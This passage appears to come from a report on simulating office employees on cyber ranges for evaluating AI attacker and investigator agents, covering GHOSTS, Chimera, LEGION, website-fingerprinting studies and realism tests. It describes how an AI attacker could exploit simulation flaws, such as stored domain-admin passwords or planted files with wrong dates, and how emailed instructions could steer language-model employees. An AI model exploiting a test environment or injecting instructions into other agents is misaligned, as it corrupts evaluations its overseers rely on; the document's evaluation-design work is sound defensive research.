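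Stored passwords are the most serious flaw. The GHOSTS client logs in to other machines with a username and password that it reads from a file. For the task that queries Windows machines, CMU SEI calls the domain administrator the best choice of account. The client runs as an ordinary user, so anyone who takes over that user's account can normally read the file too. The sales clerk's workstation might then always hold the password to the entire domain, which no real clerk would need.

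If an agent found the file and used the password, the evaluator could easily credit it with credential theft and lateral movement, when it had actually exploited the simulation. Two simple remedies are to give each simulated user a separate account with few rights and to check after every run which credentials the agent used.

Preparing the workstations can also weaken them. To start GHOSTS remotely on many machines, Bennouna turned off the antivirus program's live protection, stored a login password on each machine, shared its whole system drive and switched off password protection for shared folders. These shortcuts may have been acceptable for Bennouna's purpose, which was to demonstrate background activity during an attack. On a range meant to measure an attacker, they would make the version with simulated users easier to attack than the quiet one, for reasons unrelated to the users'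 activity.

### Logging in by hand

Laprade, Bowman and Huang built *PicoDomain* (2020), a set of logs from a staged three-day attack on a small Windows office, to help researchers develop attack detectors. Automation would have added events from its own scripts and control traffic, and they criticised LARIAT for leaving such traces in both machine and network logs. K0ALA's full name includes the phrase "0 Artifact", so its designers evidently had the same concern.

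They settled on a mixture of scripts and manual work. Two scripts on the workstations browsed the web and shared files, while people logged in, logged out and restarted machines by hand through the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and can pass keystrokes to them from outside. The logins therefore needed no client on the workstation and no controller on the office network. The two scripts could still leave traces, but were limited to activities common in any small office.

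The manual logins probably affected the attack as well as the logs. The attacker's first program ran only when its victim next logged in, and the attacker got an administrator's account because the administrator logged in to an already compromised machine. This is almost exactly Dana's situation. If only the two scripts had been running, the attacker might have waited indefinitely for these logins.

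This approach is practical for five workstations over three days. Locked Shields, an exercise run by NATO's cyber defence centre, has used people to play employees on a much larger scale. Sonets (2016) studied this user simulation team in *Improving User Simulation Team Workflow in the Context of Cyber Defense Exercise*, a master's thesis at Tallinn University of Technology. In a simple exercise, members of such a team might log in each morning, send some emails and leave a workstation unattended over lunch. At Locked Shields, their main job was to open the links and files that the attacking team sent. They also checked whether services such as email still worked for ordinary users.

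The 2016 exercise had 20 defending teams, each with 46 workstations, and 26 people to play the employees, or about 35 workstations per person. All 26 were new to the job. To reach a workstation, a player connected to a management server, opened another program there and searched a long list of machines whose names did not always match those in the attackers' requests. In earlier years, copying and pasting had often failed, so players retyped long web addresses, and the attackers could wait 15 minutes for an acknowledgement. Defenders sometimes changed passwords, and the players then had to look up the new ones.

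Sonets responded by automating part of the work. The new software passed the attackers' requests to the workstations through the virtualisation system, so it needed no network connection to them. This also avoided the approach taken in the 2014 exercise, when another student installed a centrally controlled traffic program on every workstation.

Unlike a fixed timeline, people can answer an unexpected email sensibly. But the Locked Shields team opened malicious files because the attackers asked it to, so its clicks don't show that the files would have fooled an employee. To play a company's staff in a test of an AI agent, the team would have to judge each message on its merits, without knowing which ones the agent had sent. It would also have to repeat the same working day for every attempt, and AISI usually gives a model ten attempts.

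## Users driven by learned models and language models

Letting a model choose the next action could make simulated users more adaptable than scripts and easier to rerun than a team of people. A learned model chooses the action based on patterns in recordings of real people, while a language model writes it after reading a description of the situation, which can include a new email.

### Learning from recorded behaviour

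The probabilities in the invented office worker's transition table were made up, but recordings of real employees can provide better ones. If an employee left the mail program 200 times in a month and went straight to the word processor 100 of those times, the probability of that step is 0.5.

Oesch, Bridges and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, trained generative models on sequences of application use recorded on people's own machines. They describe *D2U* (2021) as the first work to do this, since earlier systems relied on network data or replayed recorded actions. The models produce new sequences that should follow the same distribution as the recordings, so a simulated user does not repeat one person's recorded day. D2U writes the sequences to configuration files, and separate software carries them out on the workstations. Other user-simulation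 software could use the same models.

The choices are in a file before the test starts, so an evaluator can give every AI agent the same simulated day, but the simulated user cannot react to anything the agent does. Like the transition table, a sequence of application names does not connect a document to the email before it. A model trained on engineers' habits would also make the twelve-person firm's sales clerk work like an engineer.

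### Operating the workstation from outside

At Airbus CyberSecurity, Dey, Costé and colleagues (2021) used machine learning to recognise what is on the screen. *Simulation réaliste d'utilisateurs pour les systèmes d'information en Cyber Range* describes their agent, which, like K0ALA, reads the screen and works the mouse and keyboard from outside the machine. It can reach a virtual machine through the hypervisor's remote display. For a physical machine, they suggest sending mouse and keyboard signals over USB and capturing the video output.

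The agent finds buttons that always look the same by comparing the screen with a stored image. When an element's appearance varies, the agent separates foreground shapes from the background and filters them by proportion, since icons are about as wide as they are tall and buttons are usually wider. A statistical model, such as a small neural network, then classifies the remaining shapes. The agent uses character recognition to read menus, file names and links. The designers avoided larger object detectors because the agent has to check the screen at least as fast as a person would, on many workstations at once.

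The agent also breaks each mouse movement into small steps with random deviations, and the cursor drifts a little while the simulated user is supposedly reading. Some malware looks for signs of a person before it runs, for example by measuring mouse speed or waiting for someone to scroll through a document.

Dey and colleagues call the agent undetectable to an attacker on the machine. It is plausible that the attacker would find no trace of it in programs or files, because the workstation needs no client, but the attacker can still judge whether the agent's behaviour makes sense. The design could also avoid the password file that weakens GHOSTS, since the agent can type the clerk's password at the login screen.

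People still have to write the scenarios, though a recording tool lets an operator adapt an action to a new program in minutes. The agent could not yet carry out administrators' tasks, so it could not have played Dana. The team also tried generating the users' emails with GPT-2, an early language model, but could use only about a fifth of them, even after small corrections.

### Connecting GHOSTS to a language model

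Later language models write much better email and can also plan a day. In an influential simulated community at Stanford University, characters remember events, reflect on them and make plans. Stanford HAI's *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* describes how researchers suggested that one character plan a Valentine's party. The character invited others, and many of them turned up at the right time and place.

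In a podcast, CMU SEI (2022) discussed its ongoing work on machine learning for GHOSTS-style characters. A component called Animator creates the characters and gives each one more than 100 details, including career, finances and family. It draws some of these details from real population data, so that characteristics common in the population are also common in the simulated workforce. During an exercise, Animator can update a character's preferences, beliefs and relationships, according to CMU SEI's *GHOSTS ANIMATOR Overview*.

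An add-on called Shadows then connected GHOSTS to a language model running on the range builder's own hardware, which suits a range with no internet access. CMU SEI's *Setting Up Shadows* lists a separate interface for each kind of request. One returns an NPC's next action, and others return chat messages, spreadsheet contents or social media posts. The GHOSTS client still has to carry out the chosen action on the workstation.

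RangerAI has since replaced Shadows. CMU SEI's *GHOSTS NPC Framework* adds that characters' beliefs in version 9 change with their interactions and experiences. These feature descriptions include no measurement of how closely a character's choices resemble an employee's.

### A morning with two agents per employee

*Chimera* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is a more ambitious system that uses language models to simulate a whole organisation. It was built to produce logs for training software that detects insider threats, meaning attacks by employees or through their accounts. Yu, Ma and colleagues simulated a games company, a financial firm and a medical institution, each with 20 employees, for a month. Each simulated employee consists of several agents, including one that plans the work and one that carries it out with a terminal, a browser and a file tool. The example below, a morning at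 the twelve-person office, is invented but follows Chimera's steps.

The sales clerk begins as a persona, a short text giving the clerk's age, job, working hours and writing style, along with an account name and the folders the clerk may open. Chimera's published example is Kenny T, a calm 38-year-old lead programmer who reads science fiction and likes to work until about 20:00.

At 8:30, the planning agent reads the persona, the firm's current goals and its notes from the previous day. It writes a schedule with mail until 9:00, then the price list, then quotes for customers. At 9:00, it tells the assistant agent to add two products to the price list. The assistant makes a tool call to open a file on the server. A tool call is a structured request that ordinary software carries out. The software returns text stating that the clerk doesn't have permission.

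The planning agent reads the error and emails Dana, whereas a user on a fixed timeline would carry on with the next task. Dana's agents reply that Dana will log in to the clerk's workstation at 10:15. Chimera updates the rest of the day's schedule after employees communicate, so the visit goes into both calendars. Dana logs in, restores access and logs out. The clerk's memory then includes a note about the repair, which the next day's plan can take into account.

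Nobody scheduled this login, but it makes credential theft possible for an attacker on the workstation. In another run, the assistant might find and edit an old copy of the price list instead, and Dana would not log in.

Chimera's agents work in Docker containers, isolated environments that share the host's operating-system kernel. For Dana's credentials to remain on a Windows workstation, a builder would have to give the agents real workstations and a directory service.

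### How human the results look

To judge Chimera's logs, Yu and colleagues asked five security experts to rate the realism of 100 entries from each of several datasets on a scale from 1 to 5. Chimera averaged 4.20. TWOS, which records students in a security competition, averaged 4.25, and CERT, a widely used synthetic dataset, averaged 1.78.

Matching TWOS is a modest achievement. Unlike most office staff, the students were active around the clock, and the publishers had masked parts of the students' messages for privacy. Half the entries the experts rated came from attacks, and they saw too few entries to have much chance of noticing odd behaviour that developed over a whole day.

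A study of web traffic provides a more objective test. In website fingerprinting, an observer who cannot read encrypted traffic tries to work out which site someone is visiting from the sizes, directions and timing of the packets. In *Redefining Website Fingerprinting Attacks with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Song, Mekala and colleagues (2025) investigated which kind of simulated browsing would best prepare a classifier for real people's traffic.

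The researchers paid 30 people to browse 20 popular sites in a laboratory for more than 100 hours in total. They also collected traffic from a scripted browser on 20 sites and from language-model users on ten of the sites. Each language-model user had a persona, such as a price-sensitive shopper. One agent generated a single command from a screenshot, and another carried it out in a real browser. The researchers split all the traffic into blocks of 5,000 packets and trained nine existing classifiers to identify the site each block came from.

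Classifiers trained on scripted traffic were up to 99% accurate when tested on scripted traffic, but in most cases less than 10% accurate on human traffic. Random guessing among the 20 sites would be 5% accurate. One reason for the drop is that people often stayed on a page for more than ten minutes, scrolling, typing and loading new content.

Classifiers trained only on language-model traffic were often three times as accurate on human traffic as those trained on scripted traffic. One reached 60% accuracy with 1,000 blocks of language-model traffic per site, while most classifiers trained on as many as 8,000 scripted blocks stayed below 17%. Adding language-model traffic to human training traffic also improved accuracy on people who were not in the training data. In a test with five sites, one classifier improved from 54% to 77%.

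The language-model users produced packet patterns much closer to those of people than the scripted browser did. It is less clear how much of that came from the language model's choices, because its users also scrolled and clicked in response to what was on the page, while the scripted browser followed fixed routes. A better script might have closed part of the gap. The comparison did not include LARIAT or GHOSTS.

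The results provide little evidence about office work, because the participants visited sites such as Amazon, YouTube and Wikipedia and did not share files, log in to colleagues' machines or answer work email. The classifiers also did not have to distinguish people from simulated users.

### What a user-hour costs

Song and colleagues estimate that their language-model traffic costs about $10 per gigabyte, compared with $35 for traffic from paid participants, but elsewhere in the paper they give a cost of less than $30 for ten gigabytes, or under $3 per gigabyte. Cost per hour is a more useful measure for a simulated office, because a clerk can spend an hour on email and generate very little traffic.

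The invented office worker completed 27 actions an hour. Suppose each action takes four calls to a language model, for instance to find a button, click it, type something and check the result. That makes 108 calls an hour. If the model reads 5,000 tokens per call (the persona, plan, recent events and screen) and writes 150, it reads 540,000 tokens an hour and writes 16,200.

Prices vary widely between models. At an assumed $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, the hour costs $0.62, with $0.54 for reading and $0.08 for writing. A cheaper design would use the model only to choose the next task, ten times an hour, and have a script do the clicking and typing.

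| | Model controls every step | Model chooses tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per hour | 108 | 10 |
| Tokens read per call | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Tokens written per call | 150 | 50 |
| Cost per user-hour | $0.62 | $0.02 |
| Twelve users for eight hours | $60 | $2 |

Simulated employees that use the model at every step would add $600 to the cost of ten attempts by an AI attacker, each lasting one working day, or $6,000 with a model ten times as expensive. Human employees would cost about $19,000 at the $20 an hour that Song and colleagues paid their participants.

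The twelve employees would also use about 53 million tokens a day, more than half of the 100 million that AISI allowed an attacker in one run. Reusing stored results for text the model has already processed could lower the cost. A locally hosted model has no per-token charge, but the builder needs enough hardware to serve all twelve at once.

### Loops, roles and refusals

The choice of model can change a simulated office as much as the choice of personas. When Yu and colleagues ran the same technology company on three models, the employees produced an average of 2,829 internal communications per log with GPT-4o, 390 with DeepSeek V3 and 349 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. An attacker searching the mail would therefore have had seven or eight times as much to read in the GPT-4o version, and perhaps more names and passwords to find.

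The simulated employees run by DeepSeek also worked until 22:47 on average, and sometimes until midnight. They kept revising documents without agreeing that the work was finished, although their instructions set limits. On the first attempt, 22.5% of individual tasks failed with Gemini, 18% with DeepSeek and 15% with GPT-4o. Most of Gemini's failures came from misusing tools, including calling tools that did not exist. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but a builder still has to check the agents' behaviour, because a monitoring tool can flag a simulated employee who edits one file all night as an intruder.

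Song and colleagues tried to reduce repetition by scoring the prompts that produced each browsing command. The score is *R* = *s* + *d* − *k*, where *s* is 1 if the command worked and 0 if it failed, *d* is a bonus of up to 0.2 for differing from recent commands, and *k* is a penalty that rises to 1 as the time taken approaches the maximum. A command that works after a quarter of the maximum time, with a bonus of 0.1, scores 1 + 0.1 − 0.25 = 0.85. Every ten rounds, the system replaces the lowest-scoring fifth of the prompts. This favours commands that are quick, successful and a little varied, but the score doesn't measure whether a person would have given them.

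Personas also add variety. Newsham, Hyland and Prince (2024) found that prompts based on five standard personality traits made language-model users behave in measurably different ways. But simulated users can differ from one another and still be poor imitations of sales clerks. A model can drift out of its role over a long day, for example by fixing its own network problem instead of asking Dana.

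Drift matters most when the attacker tries to deceive someone. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) gives reasons to expect that security behaviour is hard to imitate. People usually think about security only while trying to do something else, and the harm they are supposed to prevent may seem remote. A model that gives every suspicious email its full attention would be more careful than most employees.

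Refusals are hard to interpret for the same reason. If an attacker asks the clerk for a password and the model declines, the clerk may be acting as a well-trained employee would, or the model's developer may have trained it not to reveal passwords in any role. A reply saying that an AI model cannot help would also reveal that the clerk is simulated. Yu and colleagues report tool errors, usage limits and timeouts in Chimera, but no refusals, even though some of its employees had orders to steal data.

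### The same day does not happen twice

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and small differences between runs grow as simulated employees react to one another. Suppose each decision has a 95% chance of matching the one in the previous run. A user who makes ten decisions an hour would then repeat a full hour 60% of the time and an eight-hour day less than 2% of the time. Even with a 99.9% chance per decision, all twelve employees would repeat the day only 38% of the time.

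An evaluator can host the model locally to keep its version fixed, and can record one day's decisions and replay them in later runs. However, replay turns the employees back into scripted users, and it fails if the attacker changes something a recorded decision depends on. For example, Dana cannot repair the clerk's access at 10:15 if the attacker has already locked Dana's account.

### When the attacker and the employees affect each other

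A simulated employee that reads email can follow instructions in it. If an AI attacker emails the sales clerk, the message enters the language model's input along with the persona and the plan, and the model may treat a request in it as part of its job. The assistant agent might then run a terminal command that no sales clerk would know how to run. The evaluator would record a successful deception, although the attacker had exploited a weakness of language models rather than of people.

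Yu and colleagues recognise this risk. They treat all of Chimera's employees as untrusted, because even honest ones could do harm after reading a phishing email or a misleading message from a colleague. They limit each employee's access according to its job. On an attack range, a builder could also take away the clerk's terminal.

Simulated employees can also affect the attacker. A clerk who answers every question promptly and fully may give away far more information than a busy person would, while one who keeps replying with questions may use up the attacker's budget. Newsham and colleagues designed their simulated users to have a similar effect, as decoys that keep attackers occupied while defenders watch them. On a range meant to measure the attacker's ability, this effect would be unintended and might lower one model's score more than another's.

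Simulated employees run by language models might act as defenders without anyone planning it. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) deliberately adds language-model agents that attack or defend, and compares an attacker's performance with and without these changes to the range. Language-model employees could make that comparison less clear. If one reports a strange email and another resets a password, a range that was meant to be undefended has some defense.

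The server that runs the employees' language model is another possible target. In the Shadows instructions, it answers on port 5900, which remote-desktop software normally uses, so an attacker that found it on the exercise network might spend time trying to log in. As with the GHOSTS controller, putting the server on a separate management network would reduce the risk.

ACTING handles deception more predictably. Christou and colleagues give its simulated users predefined profiles, such as a basic or an advanced IT user, which determine how they respond to social engineering. An evaluator could combine this with a language model by letting the model write a simulated clerk's replies while a fixed rule decides whether the clerk opens an attachment. The rule would have to ignore how convincing the message was, so the test could show what an attacker does after the clerk opens the attachment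 but not how well the attacker persuades people.

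## Mail, documents, accounts and changing state

An attacker who takes over a simulated clerk's workstation sees what earlier activity left behind as well as what the clerk is doing now. The clerk can answer mail sensibly from the first minute of a test and still have an empty inbox, no browser history and an account created the day before. A busy range therefore needs mailboxes, shared files, browser histories, old logs and forgotten accounts that the builder puts in place before the test. It also needs changes while the attacker works, such as new mail, password changes, updates, new network addresses and machines that switch on and off.

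### Writing a past, or living through one

Teachers of digital forensics, the examination of computers for evidence, have the same problem. Their students practise on disk images (complete copies of a machine's storage), which should look used. *A metrics-based look at disk images* (Voigt, Freiling and Hargreaves, 2025) describes a tool that measures signs of use. It counts logins, screen unlocks, shortcuts to recently opened files, connected USB drives, website visits and searches. It also calculates the time from when Windows was installed to the last shutdown.

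A builder can copy old mail and documents onto a range fairly easily, but creating a matching system history is much harder. Forensic Focus' *TraceGen*, a talk about generating disk images, says that inserting data works when an investigator is only looking for particular files. If the investigator is reconstructing events, the builder would have to alter every related event log and registry key (an entry in Windows' database of settings), which the talk calls almost impossible. For example, if the sales clerk is supposed to have opened the price list last November, the workstation needs a login from that day and a shortcut to the file, and the file server needs a record that the clerk opened it.

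Browser history is manageable to simulate because Firefox keeps it in one database. In *Addressing the dataset gap problem with Generative AI*, Plankl, Göbel and Baier (2026) had a language model write the commands that add visits to that database. The model took web addresses from a live Google search, so the sites existed. The resulting histories had accurate page titles and a plausible order, but some Firefox-specific fields kept the process from being fully automatic.

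The alternative is to run a simulated user and let the machine record the activity itself. In *Re-imagen* (Voigt, Freiling and Hargreaves, 2024), a language model invented Maximilian, an accountant in Berlin who likes photography and cycling, and planned 33 web searches for him in nine sessions. Other software then carried out the plan from outside the machine. The traces agree with each other because the searches really happened. But the history builds up in real time, so this one took three days to produce, from Friday morning to Sunday evening, and a two-year history would take two years.

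A builder can save time by reusing a machine that has already run for a long time. Voigt and colleagues list eight practice images, six of which cover between 2 and 31 days. One covers 609 days because its maker started from a machine that had performed random actions daily for another project. But copying such a machine to twelve workstations would give all twelve employees the same history.

Moving the clock forward between sessions is quicker, but Windows logs the change, and the 2025 measuring tool counts clock changes as possible anomalies. A reasonable compromise for a range is to insert the older mail and documents, then run the simulated users for a few weeks so that at least the recent system history is genuine.

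### LEGION's simulated company

*LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) generates the records of a whole company at once to test AI agents that investigate attacks. These agents look for signs of an intruder and do not attack anything themselves. The company exists only as a database, with no machines. The database contains logins, emails, file events, running programs, network connections and similar records.

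The simulator starts from a file that describes an organisation. The file for Meridian Healthcare Partners, an invented hospital network, has about 2,800 lines. It specifies 300 employees, 350 devices, three office networks, 13 departments and 60 job titles, along with who reports to whom and which groups may use which applications.

Each job title has its own pattern of activity. A registered nurse logs in about three times a day, around the start of a shift, and almost always on site. A systems administrator logs in about eight times a day, often from outside the office, and makes an administrative change every other day on average. On Saturdays, nurses are 80% as active as on a weekday, while executives are 20% as active. Every employee also has fixed network addresses and known devices, and deviates slightly from the averages for the job. Occasionally, a surge of patients roughly doubles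 clinical staff's logins, mail and application use for about five days.

Before the simulation runs, Claude Sonnet reads the company's description and writes email scenarios. Each scenario is a conversation with the participants' roles, the text of every message and the number of hours between messages. The simulator later fills in blanks for names, files and deadlines. It picks 60% of recipients from the sender's department, 30% from neighbouring departments and 10% at random, and attaches a file to 40% of messages.

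The prompts specify five conversations per department and 24 others, for a total of 89 at Meridian. Three hundred employees would probably use these up within days. An attacker who read many of the mailboxes would then find the same conversations repeated with different names.

The model also writes a file catalogue, which gives each document a path, an owner, a date and a sensitivity label. About 15% of the files are confidential. Each entry describes the document's contents in one or two sentences instead of including the document. That is enough for an investigator reading logs, but an attacker on a range would try to open the file.

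The catalogue also shows how easily a simulated history can fail to match current activity. Its prompt specifies file dates from January 2022 to March 2025, but the simulated events take place in March and April 2026. In one published record, from 13 April 2026, an employee shares "the October exec meeting minutes" with a colleague, and the attached file's name gives the date as October 2024. The simulator could fill a blank in the message with a current date, but the model had fixed the file's name in advance.

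Four kinds of harmless event imitate an attack:

- Senior staff work late at night.
- Travelling managers log in from unfamiliar places, half the time on an unknown device.
- Employees handle about four times as many files as usual.
- Someone fails to log in about four times and then succeeds.

The simulator limits each employee to three such events in the simulated period.

Last, it inserts one of 74 attacks designed by a security expert and chooses a new victim, new attacker addresses and new timings for each run. The attacker can use a resource only after obtaining credentials for it, and the victim keeps working between the attacker's steps.

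### What the investigating agents found

An agent in the LEGION test received a short alert, which might contain one employee's email address and the time of a suspicious message. It could call a language model up to 20 times (GPT-5.5 in the main experiment) and search the records with tools modelled on commercial security products. Amouyal and colleagues tried five ways of organising the agent. They used the records of Meridian, which had 600,000 events, and of a larger company, which had more than two million.

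They scored the agents' reports on indicators of compromise, such as the attacker's network addresses, domains and email addresses. The reports contained 82–88% of the true indicators (the recall). Only 61–72% of the indicators they listed were true (the precision), so roughly a third of those in a typical report had nothing to do with the attack. Precision varied more with the choice of model, ranging from 40% to 85% in a smaller comparison of four other models.

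Attacks that lasted about an hour were easier to trace than those lasting several days. The agents' searches found 97% of the events in the shorter attacks, but 82% in the longer ones at Meridian and 86% in the longer ones at the larger company. In a fraud that redirected an invoice payment over several weeks of ordinary-looking mail, the agents reached only 38–75% of the expected findings, depending on how they were organised. They also struggled with an employee who downloaded files in bulk before resigning, because all the downloads used valid credentials and only their number and timing were suspicious.

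Adding noise made surprisingly little difference. For one type of agent, tripling the harmless events that look suspicious lowered precision from 69% to 67%, and tripling all employee activity lowered it to 65%. Recall fell by one or two points.

One of the tools may explain part of this, because it looks up addresses, domains and files in a threat-intelligence feed that LEGION builds from the answer key. A manager's login from a hotel abroad and an attacker's login might look alike in the records, but the tool would return "malicious" only for the attacker's address. Real feeds miss many new attacks. Even the most restricted version of the test kept this tool, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well agents separate harmless from hostile activity using the records alone.

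The scores are even weaker evidence about attacking agents. The investigators queried a finished database in which nothing changed and nobody noticed the queries. An attacker on a range has to deal with changes and the risk of being noticed.

### Making the records agree

Suppose the builder of the twelve-person office has hidden a file-server password in a text file and written a mail thread to lead the attacker to it.

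| Sent | From | To | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March, 09:12 | Sales clerk | Dana | I haven't been able to open the price list since the weekend. |
| 2 March, 09:40 | Dana | Sales clerk | The server move broke some permissions. Yours should work now. |
| 2 March, 09:44 | Dana | Sales clerk | If it happens again, there's a login in Handover/notes.txt on the shared drive. |

The thread reads naturally, but notes.txt has a creation date of 14 May, the day the builder assembled the range, while every other file in the folder dates from January or February. Copying a file can give it a new creation date, so the mismatch alone doesn't prove that someone planted the file, but an agent that notices it has good reason to suspect so.

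The agent could then find the remaining clues by looking for other files dated 14 May, without reading any more mail. The same slip could make the range harder for a more cautious agent. That agent might decide that the password is a trap, since defenders sometimes leave false credentials to catch intruders, and give up the only route to the payroll folder.

A program could have caught the wrong date before the test. It would check that:

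- both accounts existed on 2 March, and Dana was logged in at 09:40
- the file is in the folder that Dana names, is older than the message, and is one the clerk can open
- the login in the file works
- Dana's account has the login history of someone who looks after servers.

The last check needs some model of each job, which LEGION's job titles could supply. If the clerk's account logs in to servers at three in the morning, the builder should have a reason for it. Forgotten accounts need a history too. A salesperson who left in 2024 should own some old files and appear in old mail, but the account should show no logins after the departure.

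Härer (2026) built a checker for classroom exercises in which students investigate a simulated attack, described in *Model-Based Authoring of SOC Simulation Exercises for Cybersecurity Education*. A central model holds all the times, addresses and file references, and ordinary software produces the exercise from it. A language model writes only the descriptions of the alerts. The checker compares values in the finished exercise with the central model and verifies that events follow their causes and that the evidence for each task exists.

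Härer planted four faults, including a changed machine address and a task that referred to missing evidence. The checker caught all four and reported nothing wrong in the correct version, but four faults are too few to show how many it would miss. The checker also does not check the text that the language model wrote. In the office thread, it could check the path to notes.txt only if the builder had stored that path as a separate field.

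Generating all the records from one source prevents many disagreements between them. Cisco Talos' *Introducing EvidenceForge* presents an open-source generator that produces security logs in more than 20 formats from a single record of each event, so a login has the same time and identifier in every log that covers it. The generator also adds any events that must come first, such as an address lookup before a connection to a named server. An AI model helps the user write the scenario, but an ordinary program generates the logs, because small errors in their thousands of linked values would ruin them.

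Language models do make such errors. In experiments by Plankl and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini sometimes had characters use files before creating them, and no rewording of the prompt reliably stopped it. The newer GPT-5-mini followed the rules. But when the prompt gave no date, GPT-4o-mini set its scenarios in 2023 and GPT-5-mini in 2025, probably because of when their training data ended. People make similar mistakes. Voigt and colleagues describe an older practice case in which students noticed a character using Ubuntu Linux before its first release.

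A checker can also be too strict. Real offices have dead links, misfiled documents and mail to people who have left, so a builder who corrects every mismatch makes the simulated office unrealistically tidy. It is better to keep a list of intended exceptions and have the checker report every other mismatch.

### Changes during the test

During a test, some changes hinder the attacker. A stolen password stops working when its owner changes it, a machine may have a new network address in the morning, and an update can remove the weakness the attacker was about to use. Other changes help the attacker, such as a new email that mentions a server for the first time.

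New mail has to follow on from earlier mail. LEGION's conversation templates would suit this, because they already specify how many hours pass before each reply. Simulated employees run by a language model, like those of Yu and colleagues, can instead write replies as needed, provided the model writes better than the GPT-2 generator at Airbus.

Every change also has to reach the programs that play the simulated users. If the builder changes a clerk's password in the directory but not in the program that plays the clerk, the program will keep trying the old one. The directory may then lock the account, which would stop the clerk's activity for the rest of the test. The builder also has to decide before the test how to handle software updates, and has to know whether an update will close the intended attack route partway through. An isolated range needs its own update server.

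### Restoring a range that is supposed to change

Evaluators usually want every attempt to begin from the same state, so they typically restore a snapshot, a saved copy of each virtual machine's disk and sometimes its memory. This undoes everything the last attacker did, but it also resets the simulated office to the moment of the snapshot.

Suppose the builder took the snapshot on 14 May and an evaluator restores it on 23 July. If the clocks jump to July, the newest message in every mailbox is ten weeks old, and all the browser histories stop on the same day. Under the default settings of a Windows domain, login tickets expire after ten hours, so any saved in the snapshot are no longer valid. User passwords expire after 42 days under the same defaults, so the simulated employees may have to choose new ones, which a simple script cannot do.

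The clocks may not all jump together, either. By default, the directory service rejects a ticket request from a machine whose clock is more than five minutes off. A workstation still set to May might be unable to log anyone in through a server set to July, and the evaluator could easily blame the agent for the resulting failure.

One solution is to keep all the range's clocks in May, by giving it its own time server and switching off the virtual machines' automatic clock correction, so that dates inside the range agree. The agent may still notice that its own tools show a different date. If the range has internet access, connections to secure websites may also fail, because certificates issued since May would not be valid yet.

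Another solution is to add ten weeks to the dates of all mail and files. Using a whole number of weeks keeps Monday's mail on a Monday. The shift works for dates in message headers and for blanks like LEGION's, but not for a file with "October 2024" in its name or a message that wishes everyone a happy new year.

The builder could also regenerate the history for each test date. A seed, the starting number for a program's random choices, makes this repeatable because the same seed always leads to the same choices. EvidenceForge uses a seed, so the same scenario file always produces identical logs.

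The builder can schedule changes during the test by time since the start, such as a reply after 40 minutes and a password change after three hours. Each agent then meets the same planned changes whatever the date. The range should also record what actually happened, as Re-imagen does by logging when each action began and saving a screenshot afterwards.

A restored range also needs time to settle before the attacker starts. The machines synchronise their clocks and renew their addresses, waiting mail arrives, and the simulated employees log in and obtain new tickets. If the range resumes at 07:30, the attacker might start at 10:00. It is safer to start the attacker only once the clocks agree, mail is flowing and the expected users are logged in than to rely on a fixed time.

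Letting the office settle for two and a half hours before each of ten attempts would add 25 hours of running time. To avoid this, the builder can take the snapshot at 10:00, after the office has settled, and include the machines' memory. Every attempt then starts mid-morning with sessions already open. The tickets remain valid only if the clocks also resume at 10:00 on the original date. The builder also has to save all the machines at the same moment, or connections between them will break when the machines resume.

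## Testing whether simulated activity looks real

How realistic a range's traffic, simulated users and history need to be depends on what the range is for. A builder can use at least four standards. One is that the simulated traffic has the same statistics as real traffic, such as the same spread of file sizes. Another is that a classifier, a program trained to sort examples into groups, cannot tell the two apart. A third is that the range fools an attacker. A fourth is that a test on the range gives the same result as it would on a real network, which is what an evaluator of AI agents ultimately wants.

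A range can meet one of these standards and fail another. A classifier that uses only connection records might misclassify GHOSTS traffic as real, while an attacker on the workstation could find ghosts.exe running. A simulated office that no attacker would believe is real could still give the right result if the agent searches its mailboxes as it would search real ones.

### The classifier test

To run a classifier test, a researcher collects equal numbers of real and simulated working days, trains a classifier on some of them and tests it on the rest. Because guessing would be right half the time, accuracy near 50% means the classifier found no difference, and accuracy near 100% means it found a reliable one.

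Suppose a test set has 100 real days and 100 simulated ones, and the classifier uses only whether the workstation was idle for half an hour around midday. There was such a break on 80 of the real days and 30 of the simulated ones. If the classifier labels days with a break as real and the rest as simulated, it gets 80 real days and 70 simulated days right, for an accuracy of 75%. The best possible accuracy with any yes-or-no feature on a balanced test set like this is ½ + *d*/2, where *d* is the difference between the shares of real and simulated days that have the feature, here 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If the builder gives the simulated users a lunch break on 80 days, *d* falls to zero and the best possible accuracy falls to 50%.

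The lunch break then no longer distinguishes simulated users from real ones, but another feature might. Another classifier could measure the breaks and find that every simulated one lasts exactly 30 minutes. A poor classifier, or one with too little training data, will also score about 50%. Scores also vary by chance, and with 200 test days, guessing scores between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time.

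If a classifier separates simulated from real activity with high accuracy, the reason also needs checking. When all the simulated machines run a newer version of Windows than the real ones, the classifier may be telling them apart by version rather than by what their users do.

### PHASE and the Caldera Human plugin

Lamp, Hiser and colleagues (2025) used a variant of this test in *PHASE*. They trained classifiers to tell people's computers from other devices on a university network, then checked which group some simulated users resembled more.

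Their data came from Zeek, a network monitor that logs each connection's time, duration, size and outcome, but not its contents. A panel of five people who knew the network labelled the devices from address records. The panel counted desktops and laptops as people's computers. The other group included printers, thermostats, server clusters and virtual machines used for experiments. The panel left out phones, whose addresses changed.

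Each example was one device's activity for one day, divided into 1,440 minutes. Within each minute, Lamp and colleagues averaged the numerical values and kept the most common value of every other field, such as the protocol. The classifier, a neural network, then processed the whole day in order, so it could learn patterns across a working day as well as short bursts of activity. The researchers withheld the devices' addresses, which the classifier might otherwise have memorised. They trained one classifier per academic term and tested each on days held back from training.

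| Term | Days | People's computers | Other devices | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 51 | 50 | 229 | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| Autumn 2024 | 125 | 103 | 250 | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| Spring 2025 | 115 | 117 | 258 | 95.4% | 96.0% |

Plain accuracy can be misleading here because 82% of the devices in the summer were not people's computers. A classifier that labeled every device "not a person" would have been about 82% accurate, but its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two groups, would have been only 50%. The real classifiers did well on both measures.

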